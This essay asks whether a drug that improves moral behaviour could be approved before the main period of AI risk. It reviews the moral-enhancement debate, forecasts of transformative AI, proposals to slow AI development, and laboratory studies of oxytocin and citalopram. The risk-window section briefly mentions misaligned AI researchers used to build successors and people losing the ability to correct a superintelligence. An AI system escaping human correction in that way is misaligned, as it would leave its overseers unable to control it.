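# Could a drug that improves moral behaviour be approved before the main period of AI risk?

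## The proposal and the timing objection

Moral enhancement means making people morally better. For most of history, people have pursued it through upbringing, schooling, religion and law. Since 2008, philosophers have also debated using drugs, brain stimulation and genetic changes to act directly on moral motivation. A moral enhancer is a drug or other biomedical intervention meant to improve moral motivation or conduct, for example by increasing altruism or a sense of fairness.

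The philosophers Ingmar Persson of the University of Gothenburg and Julian Savulescu of Oxford made the best-known case for developing moral enhancers in a 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement, and at greater length in a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. They argued that technology has increased the power to do harm faster than moral motivation has grown, and that this gap now threatens human survival. They concluded that research into biomedical ways to close the gap was urgent.

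A drug that improves moral behaviour may still do some good against the dangers of nuclear weapons or climate change if it arrives in thirty years. But many forecasters expect advanced AI within a few years, so people may have already made the important decisions about it by then.

### The argument

The 2008 paper made five claims, which Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quoted in full before attacking them. In substance they are these:

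1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing good on the same scale.
2. Scientific progress gives small groups, and even single people, the power to harm millions. Cognitive enhancement (drugs or other means of improving memory and reasoning) would speed this up.
3. In a population of billions a few people will want to use that power, unless humanity as a whole becomes morally better.
4. Moral enhancement on the necessary scale is not possible now and is not likely to be possible soon.
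5. So scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse, until someone finds effective moral enhancers and people use them.

Much of the early debate was about the first claim. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) defended it with an everyday example. Most of their readers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many. They argue that this is because a life depends on many conditions at once, so removing any one of them ends it, while preserving it requires them all. The extreme case is what they call ultimate harm, which makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, and nobody can confer a benefit of the same magnitude.

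Harris thought the claim absurd. He pointed to a passenger on a flight to Detroit in December 2009 who overpowered a man with a bomb and probably saved all 290 people on board, and to the eradication of smallpox, which goes on saving lives indefinitely. Persson and Savulescu replied that such rescues require an existing threat, and that the smallpox campaign took ten years, whereas terrorists who released the virus in every major airport could kill as many people far more quickly. Persson and Savulescu seem to have the stronger argument about speed.

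Persson and Savulescu think better schools would not be enough, because human moral feeling evolved in small groups with simple tools and still favours kin, neighbours and the near future. Reasoning can show people that strangers and later generations count too, but it does much less to make them act on that knowledge. Persson and Savulescu suspect that this is why morals have improved so little compared with technology since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. They take altruism and a sense of justice to be the core moral dispositions. They argue that both have a biological basis, citing resemblances between identical twins and average differences in empathy between women and men, and that medicine should therefore in principle be able to alter both.

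That last step is weaker than it looks, because drugs can't necessarily change a trait just because it is biological. Height has a biological basis too, but no pill makes an adult taller. At most, the step shows that looking for a moral enhancer is not foolish, which is close to what the two philosophers claim. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), they denied ever promising a "magic bullet" and described biomedical means as one part of a larger effort that includes cultural and social measures.

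### What the proponents concede, and Fenton's reply

Persson and Savulescu admitted in their fourth claim that no adequate enhancer was in prospect, and they have repeated this in most of what they have written since. In 2011 they wrote that discovering and applying the techniques would take time, "quite possibly too much time".

The 2012 book went further, stating that nobody had yet discovered a biomedical means of moral enhancement with sufficiently precise effects, and that perhaps nobody ever would (quoted in Andersson's 2014 blog post, *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*). The book described this as unsurprising because research into moral enhancement was "a tiny field that is only a few years old".

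Precision matters because a drug can change moral behaviour in the wrong way, for instance by making people kinder to their own group at the expense of outsiders. The youth of the field was a fair excuse in 2012, but it becomes less convincing each year. The protocol *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* shows that by January 2025 ethicists had enough literature on a single class of drugs to plan a review.

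The philosopher Thomas Douglas, who also published a paper on the subject in 2008, was more hopeful. He thought that enhancers acting on fairly simple emotional drives might come in the "medium term", but gave no number of years. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014), a review of 85 publications, quotes his remark but concludes that many authors overestimated both the science and the practical feasibility of what they were discussing.

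Elizabeth Fenton, then at Harvard, raised a different difficulty in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010). She argued that finding a biological moral enhancer will take significant scientific progress, and probably the cognitive enhancement that would accelerate it. But the 2008 paper presents scientific progress as the source of the danger, so slowing science to reduce the threat would also delay the remedy. Fenton's answer was that Persson and Savulescu had undervalued the benefits of science, which might include rescue from climate change, and that holding it back could be more dangerous than letting it continue.

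When Harris made a similar charge, Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never asked anyone to pause cognitive enhancement. They said society could pursue both kinds of enhancement and steer some of the faster science towards moral enhancers. But they also describe moral enhancement as "dependent on the continued advance of science", and so accept Fenton's premise. A later paper, *The current debate*, objects that they never answered this part of Fenton's critique.

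Gordon and Ragonese took this objection further in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022). If cognitive enhancement must wait for moral enhancement, and moral enhancement needs the discoveries that cognitive enhancement would bring, they call the result a "spinning wheel of delays". To end the delay, they propose giving cognitive enhancers first, under regulation, to the researchers who are looking for moral ones. Members of the public who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to wait, and then accept moral enhancement as a condition of getting it.

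Fenton's point implies that faster science does not automatically help the drug arrive before the danger, because the timing of both depends on the pace of science. The connection is closer with AI, since the systems that might speed up drug research may also be the source of the risk.

### The objection

The timing objection takes the proponents' concession and adds a deadline. Applied to AI, it runs as follows:

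1. The danger from advanced AI peaks by some date.
2. No moral enhancer can reach the people who matter by that date.
3. So no moral enhancer can reduce that danger.

Line 3, the conclusion, follows if an enhancer lowers the danger only by changing the people who take it, which seems a safe assumption. It does not cover any danger that remains after the peak, or other reasons for wanting people to be kinder or fairer.

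Premise 1 rests on forecasts of transformative AI and evidence about the risk window. Transformative AI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including AI research, though forecasters define it somewhat differently. The risk window is the period in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and human decisions can still change the outcome. The premise depends on how long this window stays open as well as on when transformative AI arrives. A drug developer would have more time if transformative AI arrived in 2028 and the window stayed open for twenty years than if it arrived in 2035 and the window closed within a year.

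The original argument contains nothing that corresponds to premise 1. Persson and Savulescu mentioned AI once in 2011, in a list with biological weapons, nanotechnology and cyberterrorism, but their main concerns were other risks. The philosopher Nicholas Agar notes in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* that the climate crisis is the most prominent part of their book's case for moral enhancement. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) discuss engineered smallpox, nuclear terrorism and the overuse of natural resources at length, and cite the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation has no better than even odds of lasting the century. They want humanity to survive for many centuries, and they grant that finding an effective enhancer "may take decades".

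On that horizon, the two statements are reasonably consistent. Nuclear and biological weapons carry some risk every year, with no obvious final year, so an enhancer that arrives late still reduces the remaining risk. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, reason similarly. They cannot say when the goals of moral enhancement will become achievable, but they have in mind processes that may take decades or centuries to show their effects. A thirty-year delay would weaken their case, but it would defeat a case that rested on AI alone if the window had closed by then.

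Premise 2 needs several other kinds of evidence. Laboratory studies bear on whether any known compound improves moral behaviour. Past drugs show how long trials take and how often they fail, and regulators' rules determine what a company could ask them to approve. Evidence of faster routes counts against the premise, which rules out not only newly invented compounds but also repurposing (developing an existing drug for a new use) and off-label use (prescribing an approved drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved). Because a single sufficiently fast candidate would refute the premise, showing that one candidate is slow is not enough to establish it.

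### What a drug must pass through

Persson and Savulescu discuss pharmaceutical, neurological and genetic ways to improve moral behaviour. Genetic selection only affects people who are not yet born, so it would come too late to help if the deadline is near. A drug is the most likely of the three to reach large numbers of living adults, but a new drug has to go through a set process of testing and approval.

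In drug discovery, researchers search for a compound that acts on a target in the body, often a receptor or an enzyme, that they have linked to the effect they want. For a moral enhancer, they would need to know which targets influence altruism or fairness without affecting much else.

The preclinical stage covers the laboratory and animal work done before human trials. Its main purpose is to find out whether the compound is poisonous and at what dose. Animal tests can also give hints about whether it works, though rats are a poor model for human moral reasoning.

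Phase 1 trials test the drug in a small number of people, usually healthy volunteers, to study its safety, dosage and how the body handles it. Phase 2 trials test it in a larger group, normally patients with the condition, for early signs of benefit. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in enough people to confirm the benefit and detect less common harms.

In the United States, the company then submits a new drug application, the file of evidence that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA approves a drug for an indication, meaning a particular condition in a particular group of patients. This is awkward for a moral enhancer because nobody has classified a lack of virtue as a disease, as one author in the review by Specker and colleagues remarks.

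Distribution comes last. Approval allows a company to sell a drug, but the company must still manufacture and price it, doctors must prescribe it, and people must be willing to take it.

### Three meanings of "in time"

"In time" can mean at least three things: a laboratory has a compound that does what its makers hoped, a regulator has approved it, or enough of the right people are taking it. The drug can reduce the danger only if people take it, but a forecast of either of the first two dates is easily mistaken for a forecast of the third. The events also don't have to happen in that order. If a medicine already on the market turned out to improve moral behaviour, some people could be taking it off-label long before any regulator considered it for that purpose, if one ever did.

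Harris drew a similar distinction in 2010, when he predicted a long wait until moral enhancement became possible, perhaps a longer one until it became universal, and a still longer one until anyone knew whether it was working. Drug regulators require some evidence of benefit before a drug goes on sale, so part of that last wait would come before approval. But trials would measure generosity or aggression in their participants, and could not show that a drug had prevented a catastrophe.

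How many people would need to take the drug depends on the danger. Where a single malicious person could kill millions, nearly everyone would have to take it, and Harris quotes the 2008 paper as requiring an enhancement that "extends to all of us". A commenter on Andersson's post doubted that the drug would need to reach everyone to be useful, and suggested that employers might prefer enhanced police officers, doctors and bankers, which would lead many people to take it to advance their careers. For AI, the number might be small if what matters is the conduct of a few company heads, senior researchers and officials, or very large if anyone with access to a capable system could misuse it.

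Somebody would also have to run the programme, and Andersson asks who, since the proposal assumes that people are morally deficient. Persson and Savulescu call this the bootstrapping problem. They accept that some risk of misuse will always remain, but expect the practice to become safer as it continues and people improve. That would take a long time. So would their suggestion that compulsory enhancement, if it were ever justified, would probably be most effective in children, because a child who took the drug today would not be in charge of anything for at least twenty years.

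## When transformative AI is expected, and how long the risk may last

A drug approved in twenty years would come far too late if the shortest forecasts of transformative AI are right, but might come just in time if the longest are. Forecasters disagree partly because they define transformative AI differently and partly because they expect AI to speed up its own development by different amounts.

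### The forecast for 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and has revised its forecasts several times since.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without any AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect the first in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that the second will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Transformative AI falls somewhere between the two milestones.

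The dates moved mainly because of an investigation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It reviewed performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

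From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate (four fifths of a doubling, or 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, they had estimated the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at below 4%, even with the most aggressive version of their model.

A doubling of overall progress requires much more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why:

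1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so between four and nine times.
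3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the necessary speed-up to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but points out that better AI would speed up researchers further, and that naively extrapolating this loop leads to superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the speed-up into a date. The simplest extends the recent trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing research directions and experiments) in a straight line. It gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending the speed-ups that employees report gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was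 February 2027. The median is later when they also require the runs to match the slower pace of May 2026.

These methods agree fairly well, but most of them depend on data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR's central estimate is also uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check the remaining evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR also writes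 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A year of changing dates

In December 2025, the same group's *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model it replaced, which had predicted superhuman coding in 2027 or 2028. The main reason was a more cautious view of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. METR's report later raised the estimate of this speedup.

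The new model tracked a milestone called the automated coder, which comes before the superhuman researcher. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved the dates earlier again, as did *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) in August.

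| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision was based on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

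In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI already doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would amount to an automated coder. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. All three inputs are judgements. The starting value of two lies between a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, and an Anthropic staff survey that averaged four.

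The medians come with a lot of uncertainty. Lifland's 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070. By November Lifland, like the others, expected the more demanding milestone, the superhuman researcher, in 2027. People who change their minds this quickly are responding to evidence, but a forecast that can shift by years because of one report could also shift back.

Several other dates fall near the end of the decade. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's goal should not count as an independent forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under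 30%, about double the previous figure. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and 50% by 2033 as of February 2026, based on nearly 2,000 responses and its own four-part definition of AGI.

### The forecast for 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and asked about AGI.

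In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the AI system being forecast must be on commercial sale and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it did.

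The median expert gave transformative AI an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 only applies if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is rough, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. The overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s, but a 20% chance by 2039 is still far too large to ignore.

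### Why the two disagree

Different definitions explain some of the gap. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company, at enormous cost, and still be very bad at accountancy or law. LEAP's threshold covers every office job, at a price customers would pay, and several hundred people must then agree that an AI has met it, which might happen years after the event. Wording also mattered in a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, where the median forecast was either 2047 or 2116 depending on how the question described the milestone.

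But different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement between these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, while the median LEAP expert gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, even though top-expert-dominating AI requires more skill than LEAP's 90th-percentile standard.

Their forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas LEAP's experts had to allow for regulation and public resistance as well as technical failure. The panel answered six months before METR published its findings, and nobody knows how much those findings would have changed its answers. Its answers had changed little before then. Of the participants who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040.

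The remaining disagreement is over how much AI will speed up its own development. If AI that is better at AI research soon produces still better AI, a few years of ordinary progress could happen in months. Dates like LEAP's become much more plausible if experiments, data or chips limit this feedback, or if skill at coding does not carry over to the messier work that most professionals do. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but most of its evidence involved tasks with clear answers.

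### How earlier forecasts have fared

Many early predictions about AI gave dates that were too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists Herbert Simon's claim in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The archive also includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected humanlike computers by about 2010. The AI Futures Project thinks Moravec did comparatively well, because he predicted from trends in computing power and in 1999 revised his date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 and predicted a date in the late 2020s.

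More recent forecasts have tended to be too late. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain and when somebody could afford it, arriving at a median of 2050. According to a later review, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%.

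Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, as developments they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

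Todd was a LEAP panellist and scored his own forecasts too. He was more optimistic than most, and had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it could do so in April. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

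The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Few people who gave that figure can have expected a probable solution the following year, though even a confirmed solution wouldn't show that the figure was wrong.

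AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to point the other way. By September 2026, only one of its five settled predictions had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site selects the most prominent public predictions and grades them by their deadlines, so it mostly shows that famous people name dates too early. That is compatible with Todd's finding that they were only slightly too early.

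*AI 2027* has a mixed record. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The blog Second Thoughts had objected to an earlier figure of 65% because it rested largely on benchmarks and data centres, while the speed-up from AI, which drives the scenario, was only 17% of the predicted level. METR's report reversed that assessment of the speed-up, and by November the AI Futures Project put it five months ahead of the scenario.

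This record is a good reason to move LEAP's dates earlier, but a weaker reason to accept 2027, because the errors were mostly in forecasts of benchmarks, mathematics and revenue over a year or two, whereas LEAP's threshold covers nearly all office work. The cautious forecasters have so far been right about the economy as a whole. Todd and most others expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

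### When the risk window opens and closes

Many of the important human decisions come before transformative AI arrives, as companies decide how fast to train new models, how much to spend on safety and whether to let AI design its successors. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, which means making its aims reliably match what people intend. They also think that using a misaligned one to build better AI would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. If they are right, the people whose conduct matters most are already in their jobs.

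The models available in mid-2026 were probably not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research by its July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The window, strictly defined, may therefore not have opened yet, or may only just be opening. This matters less for the timing objection than it seems, because a drug that makes decision-makers more careful would also be useful during the preparation.

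The most obvious way for the window to close is a catastrophe, and how soon one could happen depends partly on how quickly AI improves once it can do its own research. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The group's August model made the fastest transitions less likely, because a company must train a new model before it benefits from better software. People might already have lost the ability to correct a superintelligence by the day it appears, even if any disaster comes later. In November 2020 Kokotajlo put the chance of reaching a "point of no return" by 2030 at about 50%, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

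Other experts see a smaller danger that lasts much longer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert estimate of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. On those figures, about 85% of the risk before 2050 falls after 2030, which leaves time for slower remedies. The same page cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Someone who accepts Amodei's estimate has much more reason to look for any remedy, but can't tell from the estimate alone whether the risk falls in 2028 or 2045.

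The window could also close because the danger ends. Reliable safety methods would remove the risk that AI pursues aims nobody gave it, but people could still use an obedient AI to do harm, and their morals would matter as much as before for that risk. A lasting international agreement could end the danger if governments enforced it, while a temporary one would keep the window open for longer.

### Proposals to slow down

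On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They left the decision to slow down for later, so the letter doesn't imply any particular delay.

On November 30, Amodei published a plan under which the law would restrict a much stronger new model from helping to build the next one for 60 to 90 days (Radar Digital, *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit*, 2026). Anthropic itself will try a 14-day version of this wait, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), to January at the earliest (Lotz,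 *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

The total delay from such waits depends on how many generations of models they apply to. If five generations separated today's AI from superintelligence, waits of 60 to 90 days would total ten to fifteen months. Progress would be delayed by less than that, because people and older models would keep working in the meantime. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. Such a block could last much longer than 90 days if the safety problem proved hard.

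He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause. They argue that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself, so moving quickly would not secure much of a lead. Which of them is right depends on how well the companies can protect their work, and on whether other governments would join a pause or exploit it.

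In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. If it did, it would hold back American companies for as long as it stayed in force, which could be decades or only until the next Congress repealed it. On its own, it would not bind developers in other countries.

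The AI Futures Project wants an international agreement to follow the industry-wide pause. In July 2026, members of the project published "AI 2040: Plan A", which they describe as the least bad plan they know of. The date in the title is not a schedule, but if an agreement did delay superhuman AI until about 2040, it would add about thirteen years to the group's own forecast, compared with about one year from Amodei's waits.

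## What laboratory studies of candidate drugs have found

Researchers have given healthy volunteers several ordinary medicines and measured small changes in trust, sharing, prejudice and willingness to hurt others. Nearly all the encouraging results come from studies in which volunteers took a single dose and did a laboratory task within a few hours.

Apart from psilocybin and MDMA, which researchers have tested mostly as psychiatric treatments, the main candidates are these four:

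| Drug (year of study) | Existing medical use | Single dose | Healthy volunteers | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin (2005) | Childbirth and breastfeeding | 24 international units, as a nasal spray | 58 | Money entrusted to a stranger |
| Citalopram (2015) | Depression | 30 mg | 89 | Money people would give up to avoid causing electric shocks |
| Propranolol (2012) | High blood pressure and heart conditions | 40 mg | 36 | Speed at sorting black and white faces together with good and bad words |
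| Tolcapone (2015) | Parkinson's disease | 200 mg | 35 | Division of money with a stranger |

### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin is a hormone that helps mammals give birth and form attachments. Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, tested whether the hormone would also make people trust strangers. Male students in Zurich played a game for real money, in which an investor and an anonymous trustee each started with 12 units. The investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, the experimenter tripled whatever he sent, and the trustee could then return any amount of what he had. If the investor sent all 12, the trustee had 48 units and could return anything from none to all of them.

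Investors who had taken oxytocin sent 17% more on average than those who had taken a placebo. Thirteen of the 29 men on oxytocin sent the maximum every time, compared with six of the 29 on placebo. When a random mechanism replaced the trustee, oxytocin made no difference, which suggests that it affected trust in people and not willingness to take risks in general.

The paper's statistical evidence was weaker than its fame suggests. The p-value of 0.029 came from a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. A two-sided test would have given about 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

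The trustees' behaviour matters more for moral enhancement. Sending money to a stranger is partly a bet that he will share the profit, while returning money that you could safely keep is much closer to honesty. Trustees on oxytocin returned no more money than those on placebo. Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that oxytocin does not make people more prosocial in general, and warned that selfish people could misuse it to exploit the trust it produced.

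By 2015, six studies had failed to replicate the finding, according to the critical review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. Many of the follow-up studies were small or had changed the procedure, so Ernst Fehr, senior author on the original paper, joined a much larger attempt led by Carolyn Declerck of the University of Antwerp. Her team registered its hypothesis in advance and tested 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some talked in groups of eight before the game, while others never met. The University of Antwerp's *What makes us trust another person?* explains that the team expected oxytocin to work best among the men who had met, but it had no effect on them. It seemed to increase trust among men who had not met anyone and were distrustful to begin with. The team had not predicted this and advised caution.

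Fehr, Declerck and two colleagues then tested that result directly in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 359 distrustful people and kept them anonymous. Those given oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money. Adding 219 distrustful participants from an earlier study raised the figure to 16.9%, but that study probably suggested the hypothesis, so 15% is the better estimate. All the participants were men, and nobody has yet explained the effect, according to *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, the University of Zurich's announcement of the paper's publication in August 2026.

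Another recent replication had a different result. Kroll, Schruers and colleagues, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, tested 211 people and combined their results with those of 321 from Declerck's study. Any effect in the combined data was too small to interest most laboratories, and it did not depend on how trusting people were beforehand. Vogt and colleagues recruited only distrustful men, so they had a better chance of detecting an effect limited to such men. Oxytocin probably doesn't make men in general more trusting, but it may make distrustful men slightly more so.

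Even a reliable increase in trust could have the wrong moral effect. A 2011 study by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that oxytocin made Dutch participants favour their own group more strongly over Arabs and Germans. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, August 2026) reports on an experiment in which oxytocin increased donations from participants with more childhood adversity and reduced them from those with less. A company that wanted to sell oxytocin as a moral enhancer would have to find out who should not take it.

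### Citalopram and the cost of hurting people

Citalopram, a common antidepressant, slows the removal of serotonin, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. In 2010 the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues compared it with a placebo and another drug, according to the abstract that MindBlog (2010) reprinted. Volunteers considered dilemmas such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. Those on citalopram were more likely to judge the harmful act forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid.

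They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Volunteers on citalopram rejected fewer unfair offers, which Crockett's team interpreted as reluctance to harm the other player. But rejecting an unfair offer also punishes greed at the rejecter's own expense. Citalopram may therefore have strengthened altruism but somewhat weakened the sense of justice, the two dispositions Persson and Savulescu consider core.

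Hypothetical dilemmas are a poor guide to conduct, so Crockett went on to use real electric shocks. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), each volunteer made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. Sometimes the shocks were for the volunteer and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. A computer picked one choice at the end and carried it out.

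The researchers summarised each person's choices with a number, κ, for aversion to harm. Leaving out an adjustment for people's tendency to feel losses more than gains, the value of an option that brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs.

At κ = 0, a person accepts any number of shocks for a profit. As κ approaches 1, the person will give up more and more money to prevent a single shock. Setting ΔV to zero gives the price per shock at which the person is indifferent, κ/(1 − κ), so a modest rise in κ can raise this price a lot.

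Citalopram raised the average price of shocking a stranger from 44p to 73p. Over the whole experiment, people on the drug chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger than people on placebo. This is probably the most impressive result for any of the four drugs, because the choices had real consequences and the effect was larger in people who received a higher dose relative to their body weight.

However, the price people demanded for a shock to themselves rose by about as much, from 35p to 60p. Most people already demanded more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves, and citalopram did not widen that gap. It seems to have made people more averse to pain in general, without making them care more about others relative to themselves. Crockett and colleagues also found signs of more cautious decision-making. That could help someone decide whether a powerful AI system is safe to release,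 but it could also make them slow to stop a release that others had set in motion.

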